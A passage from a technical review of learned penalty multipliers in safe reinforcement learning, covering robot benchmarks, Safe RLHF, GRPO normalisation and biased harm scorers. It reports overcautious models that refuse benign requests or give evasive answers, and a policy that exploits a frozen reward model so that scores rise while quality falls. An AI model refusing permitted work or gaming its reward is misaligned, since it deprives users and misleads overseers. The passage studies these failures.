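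Theorists still rely on separate learning speeds. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) proves convergence for a robot-arm controller in which the policy, the multiplier and a learned function that certifies stability each have their own timescale.

### Starting with a strong penalty

One way to avoid the slow climb is to make the penalty strong from the start. In the worked example, starting with λ = 3 would prevent any violation. Tessler and colleagues compared fixed penalties with their learned multiplier on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. The table gives the final reward for four of the robots, with average torque in brackets.

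| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1313.1 (36.7%) | 1012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1031.5 (15.2%) |
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 (24.6%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned a reward of 2989.5 with no penalty and −2.4 with a penalty multiplier of λ = 100. Reducing λ to 0.1 barely changed the result. With a learned multiplier, the robot earned about half of the unpenalised reward, and its torque was slightly over the limit.

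Tessler and colleagues suggest that timing is the reason. Reward grows as the policy improves, so a penalty that is reasonable late in training can outweigh the reward early on. The policy then satisfies the constraint without doing the task and quickly settles into a poor local optimum. The worked example cannot show this because its objective has only one peak.

No single fixed penalty suits every robot. A penalty of 0.1 reduced Ant's reward by about a quarter and eliminated HalfCheetah's, while Swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit. Learning the multiplier λ does not always help. Walker2d was already within the limit with no penalty, and learning λ cut its reward by more than 80%.

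The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for OmniSafe, a code library used in this kind of training, also warns that a large initial penalty multiplier (λ) can lead to low reward.

### Speeding the multiplier up

Stooke and colleagues tested a faster multiplier in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so higher reward tends to bring higher cost. They trained the robots with PPO, the policy algorithm from the previous section, updating the multiplier once and the policy several times for each batch of experience.

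With the standard update, costs in most of the environments oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly. The researchers then varied K over several orders of magnitude on a harder Doggo task with a cost limit of 50. As K increased, the cost oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but reward fell when K was large.

The robots behave much more like the frictionless version of the worked example, with reward 4x, than like the original, where raising K started the oscillation. In the frictionless version, x swings by 4/√K on either side of the limit, while λ always swings between 0 and 8. Raising K from 16 to 1,600 shrinks the swing in x from 1 to 0.1, but λ covers the same range ten times as often. A fast multiplier can therefore hold the cost close to the limit while the penalty changes violently.

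The experiments on the button task suggest that the reward fell because λ was unstable. With K = 0.1, cost responded quickly, but λ jumped between extremes during the first 500 updates. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge parameter changes. This gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 the policy trains only on reward, and at λ = 9 the reward has a tenth of the weight. A policy that keeps switching between these objectives has little chance to improve at the task.

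Noise probably adds to the problem. If the measured cost varies by 20 between batches just by chance, a multiplier with K = 0.1 changes by 2.

### Adding the missing terms

Instead of choosing between a slow multiplier and an erratic one, Stooke and colleagues add the two kinds of control that the standard update leaves out. Their PID multiplier (for proportional, integral and derivative) is

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D D).

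I is the running total of past excesses, kept at or above zero. D is the latest increase in cost, or zero when the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard method.

The proportional term reacts to an excess immediately and relaxes as soon as the excess shrinks. In the worked example it adds friction, so that the equation becomes

d²x/dt² + (1 + K_P) dx/dt + K_I(x − 1) = 0.

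With K_I = 1, a K_P of 1 is just enough to stop the oscillation, and the highest x falls from 2.6 to 2.1, but the net violation is still 3. Once the cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero, so the integral term must supply all of λ*, which requires accumulating λ*/K_I of excess cost. The PID method reduces peaks and repeated violations and makes larger values of K_I usable, but it does not eliminate the violation needed to learn λ*.

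The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit, because it responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the example with K_I = 1 and no proportional term, setting K_D to 1 halves the initial speed of x and lowers the peak to about 2.3. Stooke and colleagues caution that derivative control can make training unstable. The derivative term weakens the existing friction along with the push towards the limit. Derivatives also amplify noise, so their program smooths the measurements first.

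On the harder Doggo task, proportional control with K_P at 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and reward stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced total violations during training, counted without letting cautious periods cancel them. This held on all four tasks tested, which covered three kinds of robot, until K_I reached about 0.1 and the integral term dominated. On the Doggo button task, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human overseer more time to react.

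Stooke and colleagues also address the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ* ten times larger. By the identity above, the net violation at a given K is then also ten times larger. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the policy improves.

Their solution rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so λ = 1 always means equal influence. In tests with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, training differed greatly between scales without this correction and was almost identical with it.

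### Newer controllers

*CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control makes oscillations smaller but adds settings that developers have to tune. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering, partly to reduce this tuning.

Their method replaces the fixed limit with a moving target, which starts at the policy's current cost and declines smoothly to the real limit. If the cost starts steady at 45, the limit is 25 and the rate of decline is 0.1, the target is about 39.7 after 10 units of time and about 25.8 after 50. This deliberately allows some violation early on to avoid a sudden jump in the penalty. The method also includes an observer, which estimates the effect on the cost of everything except the multiplier (such as the policy's pursuit of reward) and adjusts λ to cancel it.

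Despite the method's name, its formula is a PID controller that follows the moving target, plus a correction for the target's movement. The observer changes the three gains, and the method uses recent changes in cost to estimate how strong the observer must be.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC against the standard multiplier and PID, using four policy algorithms on two robot tasks. With PPO, the share of training spent over the limit on a car-pushing task was 68% for the standard multiplier, 62% for PID and 42% for ADRC. On a racing-car task, the shares were 81%, 72% and 47%. Some gains were much smaller. With TD3, the racing-car shares were 75%, 73% and 71%.

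The moving target seems to account for much of the improvement. In an ablation on the racing-car task with PPO, the full method was over the limit 33% of the time, compared with 79% for PID. This rose to 65% without the moving target and 54% without the observer component.

The settings still matter a good deal. Changing one of the gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training over the limit from 20% to 70%, although even the worst setting beat PID. The results are also noisy. Training with the standard multiplier and another algorithm, TRPO, was over the limit 64% of the time in the main racing-car comparison but 87% of the time in a sensitivity test on the same task.

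A different approach keeps the multiplier slow and adds a second penalty that works instantly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that apply in each state separately instead of on average over an episode. A single λ would penalise safe and dangerous states equally, so a neural network outputs a different multiplier for each state. The network makes the lag worse, because overshooting in one state tends to raise the penalty in similar states too, and the network can lose penalties that are still needed as the policy moves to new states.

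The augmented method adds (ρ/2) × violation² to the policy's loss. This penalty grows as soon as the violation does, with no need to accumulate anything. The multiplier update then uses ρ as its step size, so while the constraint is active

violation = (new λ − old λ)/ρ.

Adding this up over all the updates gives the same λ/K identity as before, with ρ in place of K. But the instant penalty makes a large step size safe. In the worked example, suppose the policy fully adapts between multiplier updates and ρ = 5, the highest value in the paper's experiments. The policy first settles at x = 1.5, then at about 1.08, then at about 1.01, and the net violation is only 0.6. Without the squared penalty, a step size of 5 would multiply the error in λ by −4 at every update (as long as λ stayed above zero), so λ would swing more and more widely.

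The second change is to how the multiplier network learns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate the value that λ should take in each state and train the network to match it, because ordinary gradient updates to the network's parameters do not produce the intended change in its outputs.

In tests on eight simulated tasks, the method combined high reward with low cost more consistently than the other methods, including a PID multiplier. PID and an earlier augmented method also reduced oscillation, but often lowered reward. Training oscillated more when the researchers kept the squared penalty but returned to ordinary gradient updates.

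This method still has a slow multiplier too. The network updates only once every 200 policy steps, because its target is meaningful only when the policy has nearly adapted to the current penalty. The convergence proof assumes that the policy adapts completely each time, and that the reward and constraints have convenient curvature, which they may not have with neural network policies.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also adds a squared penalty, here to a policy that generates actions with a diffusion model. It reports that the multipliers in existing methods that reuse old experience still often oscillate, and that these methods repeatedly produce policies with both high reward and high risk.

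### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who did not develop the PID multiplier have found smaller benefits. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared it with a standard multiplier on three tasks and found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning, though they found that it made training somewhat more stable. On one navigation task with a limit of 20, the average cost was 18.2 with PID and 19.2 without. On a robot-arm task, PID reduced the 99th-percentile cost from 14.9 to 10.9, but none of the multiplier methods had converged.

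Sootla and colleagues' own method has no multiplier. It gives the policy the cost budget remaining in the current episode, and replaces the normal reward with a large penalty once the budget is gone. This is meant to keep every episode within the limit, whereas a multiplier controls only the average cost across episodes. They acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

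A larger comparison comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained standard and PID multipliers on eight tasks, with ten runs per setting and 35 million steps per run. Neither was consistently better. These are the results for the four navigation tasks, averaged over the last 5% of training:

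| Task | Cost limit | Standard: reward | Standard: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
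| Push | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

With the strict cost limit of 10, the standard multiplier stayed within it on all four tasks, while PID did so on only one. With the looser limit of 25, the standard multiplier narrowly exceeded it on three tasks and PID exceeded it on one. A benchmark with a single cost limit could therefore have favoured either method, depending on the limit used.

The PID settings probably explain part of this. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 10⁻⁴ and K_D to zero. An excess of 17 adds only 0.0017 to λ through the proportional term, which is too little to have much effect. The controller therefore relies almost entirely on the integral term, which needs an accumulated excess of 10,000 to raise λ by 1. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, where PID ended with a cost of 27.5, λ may not have had time to catch up. The comparison shows how much depends on tuning,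 but it provides little evidence about the damping that Stooke and colleagues got from values of K_P thousands of times larger.

Tuning seems to get harder with more than one limit. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of PID settings on a task with several constraints, each with its own multiplier, and found that cost followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 10⁻³. All the multipliers act through the same policy, so when one rises, the resulting policy update can change the other costs too.

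## Safety multipliers in language-model training

Language-model training has used multipliers since at least 2019, first to limit how far a model drifts from its starting point and later to limit harmful answers. Lag matters here too, but two other problems can matter more. A learned scorer measures how harmful the answers are, so its errors distort the multiplier. A popular training algorithm can also cancel the multiplier before it affects the policy.

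### The adaptive KL penalty

A KL penalty needs a weight, usually written β. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on human judgements. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target distance and let β adjust:

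error = (KL − target)/target, cut off at ±0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β is in effect a multiplier, rising while the policy's divergence from the original model is above the target and falling while it is below. If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The cutoff reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold. Runs on the simpler tasks contained about 2,000 batches, so β had time to adjust if it changed once per batch. The penalty would still have been too weak for a policy that moved quickly in the first few dozen batches.

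This is integral control, like the standard cost multiplier, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller. Each update multiplies the previous β, so the logarithm of β is a running total of past errors.

A fixed weight can also work if developers tune it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared several values of β and found that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results.

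### A learned price on harm

The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its reference model, regardless of how its behaviour changes. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies a multiplier to harm itself. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons a cost model. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and these labels trained the cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. A cost limit of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which a model trained only on comparisons could not identify.

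The policy trains on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), the same scaling that Stooke and colleagues used. The multiplier changes by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − d),

where C is a moving average of recent costs. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds, with new settings for the multiplier each time:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
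| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Dai and colleagues plot λ only for the first round, where it fell once the average cost met the limit. They reset λ each round, so it has no continuous path across the three. They write that by the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness and made it more helpful.

The formula does show how quickly λ can move. For small steps, each update lowers 1/λ by α times the excess cost. Raising λ from a to b therefore takes a total excess of about

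(1/a − 1/b)/α.

With the first round's settings, raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 takes a total excess of 50, while raising it from 2 to 4 takes only 25. The multiplier changes faster when it is larger. With α = 0.04, a multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 needs a total excess of 225 to return to 1, compared with 22.5 under the ordinary additive update. A long safe stretch can therefore leave the penalty slow to react if the policy later becomes harmful.

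Human judges labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The drop cannot be attributed to λ alone, because the researchers also retrained the reward and cost models between rounds. From the second round on, they also added red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison of the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the learned multiplier on both goals.

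*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to models that also take images as input. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two other successors that change more of the method. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, and HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee.

### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

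Safe RLHF uses PPO with learned critics. The standard version of GRPO, the critic-free method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so that every group has the same spread.

Suppose the reward on a harmful request is 1 − p, where p is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gives harmful help. A multiplier adds a penalty of λp, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. Here are four answers to one prompt:

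| p | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 3 | Standardised, λ = 0 | Standardised, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

At λ = 0 the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.25. At λ = 3 they are −0.8 and 1. The rewards are four times as spread out, and the program divides by a number four times as large. In general,

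−(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄) / ((1 + λ) × sd(p)) = −(pᵢ − p̄)/sd(p),

where p̄ is the average of p and sd(p) its standard deviation. The factor 1 + λ disappears. λ can keep climbing without changing the policy update at all.

The cancellation is complete only because the reward and the penalty both depend on p. When they measure different things, the division distorts the multiplier instead of cancelling it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that a cost's effective weight is λ times the cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward.

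Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 and costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and that training gives both equal weight. Helpfulness varies ten times as much as cost, so it has ten times the influence on the combined score. The first answer, which is helpful but harmful, gets a standardised score of +0.90, so training makes it more likely.

The repair is to standardise each part separately and apply the weights afterwards:

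score = λ_R × z(R) − λ × z(C),

where z means "standardised within the group" and λ_R is the weight on the reward. The first answer's score falls to exactly 0, while the helpful and harmless answer gets +1. In the earlier example, with a weight of 1 on the reward, λ = 3 now makes every score four times as large, as it should.

The drawback of standardising is that it stretches every group's costs to the same spread, so a group whose costs differ by 0.001 gets the same push as one whose costs differ by 0.5. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective, but argue that it gives a more stable learning signal.

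The paper's driving experiment shows the failure in a real model. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learned to plan routes, with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. With the usual combined reward, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still did not meet the limit and kept making faster progress along the route. With the repair, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

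The vehicle stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of test scenes with the repair and 88.7% without it, both below the 99% target. On harder synthetic scenes, the repair raised the overall driving score from 0.436 to 0.516, but PPO with a standard multiplier and a critic reached 0.536.

The distortion can also make a policy too cautious. In a small grid world, each of two violations was allowed in up to 1% of cases. Training on the combined reward cut both rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, because the weights that reached the policy were larger and noisier. With the repaired version, violation rates were closer to the 1% limit.

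*SafeDojo* (2026) has adopted the repair for robot arms. It standardises task success and collision risk separately before applying the multiplier.

### When the scorer sets the wrong target

Even when a multiplier affects the policy, it still depends on an accurate measurement. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model under limits that allowed it to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. Each limit had its own multiplier, and an open 4-billion-parameter model scored the answers.

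This scorer ranked answers well, but like a cost critic, it also has to get absolute levels right, because the multiplier compares its average with the limit. Let ε be the limit and b the scorer's bias, meaning its average estimate minus the true rate. The multiplier stops moving when the estimate equals ε, or when it hits zero or its upper cap. Since the estimate is the true rate plus b, there are three possible resting states:

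| State | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between 0 and the cap | Exactly ε − b |
| Switched off | 0 | At most ε − b |
| Saturated | At the cap | At least ε − b |

If the limit is 10% and the scorer overstates the refusal rate by 4 percentage points, the policy settles at a true rate of 6%. If the error is larger than 10 points, the policy cannot meet the limit at all. On benign training prompts, Han's scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02, so the error b was 0.16. The policy would have had to refuse −6% of benign requests to meet the limit.

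The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, reaching between 1.5 and 3.0 over 80 steps, although an independent judge estimated over-refusal at about 2%. This is close to the expected increase of 3.2, since an apparent excess of 0.08 and a step size of 0.5 add 0.04 per step. The multiplier was still rising toward its cap of 10 when training ended. It penalised over-refusal that was already rare, which worked against the limit on harmful help.

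Han corrected the scorer with about 200 labelled training answers per question. A fitted curve converts each raw score into a more accurate probability without changing the order of the answers, which reduced both biases to about 0.01. The multiplier and the penalty use the corrected score, but the basic reward uses the raw score because the curve has flat steps that would erase small differences between answers.

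The table shows harmful answers on 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not in the training data, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Multiplier reaches the policy | Scorer corrected | Harmful answers | Final harm multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | (none used) | (not needed) | 8.9% | (none) |
| Limits, combined reward standardised | No | Yes | 10.2% | 3.2 to 4.7 |
| Limits, parts standardised separately | Yes | No | 7.6% | 2.10 |
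| Limits, parts standardised separately | Yes | Yes | 4.8% | 1.92 |

In the second row, the multiplier climbed higher than in any other row, but harm was no lower than with standard GRPO in any run, which confirms the algebra above. With both repairs, harm was lower than with standard GRPO in every run. Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out benign queries chosen for looking risky, and was at most 2% on a pooled set of 400.

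Han also tested the three states directly by distorting the probabilities of a second scorer, Jev, without changing their order. Raising every probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, sent both multipliers to the cap of 10 in all three runs. Cubing the original probabilities, which turns 0.5 into 0.125, switched the multipliers off. About 12% of answers were then harmful, no better than without limits. Since the scorer's ranking never changed, its average level controls the multiplier.

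The corrected limit depends on the accuracy of its labels. In a single corrected run, using a variant that skips division by the standard deviation, a text-only judge rated 7.1% of answers harmful, while a judge also given the images rated 12.6% harmful. The limits also apply to the average over training prompts, so harm can be much higher elsewhere. On HADES, an unfamiliar benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, the fully repaired method reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%.

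The harm scorer's bias also changed during training, which is a form of the reward-model lag discussed in the next section. Han therefore fitted the curve to answers from a whole earlier training run.

### Predicting the next violation

Even with an accurate scorer, the policy and the multiplier can circle the solution. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a stripped-down problem. In its simplest form, two numbers x and y update together as

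x ← x + ay, y ← y − ax.

The solution is x = y = 0, but each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + a²). With a = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. In problems of this kind, the average over the whole run can still converge, but this helps little in practice because developers deploy the final model rather than an average of all the models from the run.

Their remedy, an optimistic update, replaces the current gradient g with a prediction of the next one:

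2 × g(now) − g(previous).

If the multiplier's gradient has fallen from 4 to 2, the predicted gradient is 0, so the multiplier stops rising before the policy reaches the limit. Over a whole run, all the corrections except the latest cancel, leaving the usual running total of gradients plus an extra copy of the current one. This amounts to adding proportional control to integral control.

The theorem guarantees *last-iterate* convergence, meaning that the final policy and multiplier approach the solution. A bound on their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible answer some probability. It also assumes exact updates to the answer probabilities themselves. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that training reaches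 a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. The standard update ended with worse safety, while the optimistic one met the limit and earned a higher reward. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable, about 5 times as large as in Safe RLHF for the policy and 12.5 to 50 times as large for the multiplier. The scores also came from the same models that guided training. The tested version applies the prediction only to the multiplier, while the theorem requires it for the policy as well. The experiment is good evidence that the optimistic update tolerates large steps, but it doesn't show whether the update improves a well-tuned run.

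### Fixing the penalty instead

A more drastic option is to remove the lag by removing the learned multiplier. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method that covers training under cost limits and makes several multiplier updates for every policy update. Taken to the extreme, with a cap of Λ, the multiplier would jump to Λ whenever the cost exceeded the limit and drop to 0 whenever it was below. The penalty would then be

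Λ × max(0, C − d),

which has nothing left to learn.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train with a fixed penalty of this form. They prove that if the weight is large enough, the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount. This is because exceeding the limit can be worthwhile only if the extra reward is greater than the penalty, and bounded rewards cap the extra reward.

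The theorem requires a weight of R_max/(allowed excess), where R_max bounds the size of the reward. This is correct if rewards are never negative. If they range from −R_max to R_max, a violation can gain up to 2R_max, so the weight must be twice as large.

In the worked example from the previous section, a fixed penalty weight Λ can be too small or too large. With any Λ above 3, the value that the learned multiplier had to reach, the policy turns back as soon as it crosses the limit. With Λ = 2, x settles at 2, twice the limit. With Λ = 100 and a step size of 0.1, the instability returns, and the first step over the limit moves x back by almost 10. The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen by testing.

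People preferred the model trained with a fixed penalty to Safe RLHF's, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness on 1,172 prompts. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fixed penalty, because training also used a new cost model, which may well matter more.

Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons, so it has to give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. Pandit and colleagues found that it often reacts to alarming words. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07 on one model's answers and 0.32 on another's, while human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92. A cost model that rates even harmless answers as harmful has a large positive bias, which would raise a learned multiplier and keep a fixed penalty active.

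Han's experiments favour adapting the weight, at least over a fixed weight that still applies below the limit. In single runs with the Jev scorer, a fixed harm weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers, about the same as the learned multiplier's 7.6%. But Han chose 2 only because the learned multiplier had peaked there. Fixing the weight at 1.42, the multiplier's final value, gave 12.0%, no better than having no limit. With the other scorer, a weight of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for a learned multiplier with corrected scores.

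Fixed penalties make the most sense when developers have the resources to search for the right weight, or when violations early in training are unacceptable. Learned multipliers suit runs in which the reward scale, the scorer or the difficulty of the prompts may change. Optimistic updates keep this flexibility and reduce oscillation, but the multiplier still reaches the right value only by adjusting to violations.

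### When caution comes before usefulness

A policy can also learn to avoid harm before it learns to help. Refusing is an easy way to avoid harm, since the same vague answer works for almost any dangerous request.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found early on that some of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

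The data contributed to the problem. When collecting harmlessness comparisons, the researchers had asked people to pick the *more harmful* answer, so the data contained few examples of an excellent response to a dangerous request, such as a helpful explanation of why it is dangerous. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The researchers partly solved the problem by manually shifting the balance between the two goals, training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

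*Constitutional AI* (2022) adds that the earlier assistant could give evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It attributes this to the human judges, who had rewarded evasiveness.

Over-refusal remains common in some areas. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) gave the same biology research prompts to a range of models. Refusal rates ran from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Some of the prompts had possible dangerous uses, so refusing them may be right. The benign prompts are a better test of over-refusal, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusals did not track risk very well.

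Those figures cannot show whether training order or lag is responsible. Developers may have chosen to be strict about biology, and a single instruction can cause over-refusal without any training. When Han told the untrained base model to decline harmful requests, harmful answers fell to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of the held-out benign queries.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) offers some evidence that, when a model has become too cautious, relaxing the pressure and continuing to train may not undo the damage. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. One group of models trained for 200 steps with DPO's β at 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02, which Pollanen treats as stronger preference pressure, and then for 200 at 0.01.

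The second group ended up worse at logic, with an average score of −0.12 against +0.29, where a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. It was also worse at following formats (−1.02 against −0.76). It did worse on both measures in all five pairs of runs. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning the result depends on the path as well as the final setting.

The interpretation of this result is uncertain. In the usual derivation of DPO, β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point. The second group also trained for twice as long, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the loss without any lasting effect of the higher β. The logic score is based on only three questions, and none of the tests measured refusals. Capability did not return to the level of the shorter run after 200 further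 steps at the lower β, but the experiment does not establish that over-refusal is equally hard to reverse.

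## Reward models that fall behind the policy

A multiplier depends on the model that scores the answers, and in Han's experiments that model's bias changed as the policy changed. Reward models have the same weakness, and it is often worse because many developers freeze them before reinforcement learning starts. A frozen reward model corresponds to r = 0 in the first section's lag model.

### From comparisons to drift

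The answers that judges compare in an RLHF run usually come from the starting policy, a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Developers fit the reward model R to the judges' choices by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = average of −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For the scores of 3.0 and 1.2 in the first section, the loss is 0.15 if the judge picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.95 if it picked the other.

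This loss depends only on the answers in the comparison data, all of which came from the starting policy. The reward model will also score any other text, but those scores were not checked during training.

Developers then freeze R and train the policy π to maximise

average of R(answer) − β × KL(π ‖ π₁),

where π₁ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty (fixed, or adjusted during training as Ziegler and colleagues did). The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose R overrates one answer by 2 points. At β = 1, that answer becomes about 7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. At β = 0.25, the factor is about 3,000.

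### A worked example

Suppose answers differ only in their length ℓ, in hundreds of words, and the true quality of an answer is 4ℓ − ℓ². Quality rises up to 200 words and falls after that. The starting policy mostly writes 50 to 150 words, where longer answers are always better. A linear reward model would learn roughly R = 2ℓ + 1 from these answers.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model's score |
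|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.75 | 2 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 150 words | 3.75 | 4 |
| 250 words (new) | 3.75 | 6 |
| 400 words (new) | 0 | 9 |

The reward model ranks the three old answers correctly but the two new ones in the wrong order. It scores the 400-word answer 3 points above the other new one, which implies a 95% probability that a judge would prefer it, while the true probability is about 2%.

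If the policy's lengths before training follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective has the same bell curve shifted to the right by 0.125/β (in hundreds of words).

| β | Mean length | KL | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 100 words | 0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 150 words | 2 | 4 | 3.7 |
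| 0.125 | 200 words | 8 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 0.0625 | 300 words | 32 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.042 | 400 words | 72 | 9 | −0.1 |

The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy improves at first, but past 200 words it gets worse while the score keeps climbing at the same rate, so a developer watching only the score would not notice the change. The gap between the score and the policy's actual quality grows with the square of the distance the policy has moved, so it stays small early on and then widens quickly.

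### The early evidence

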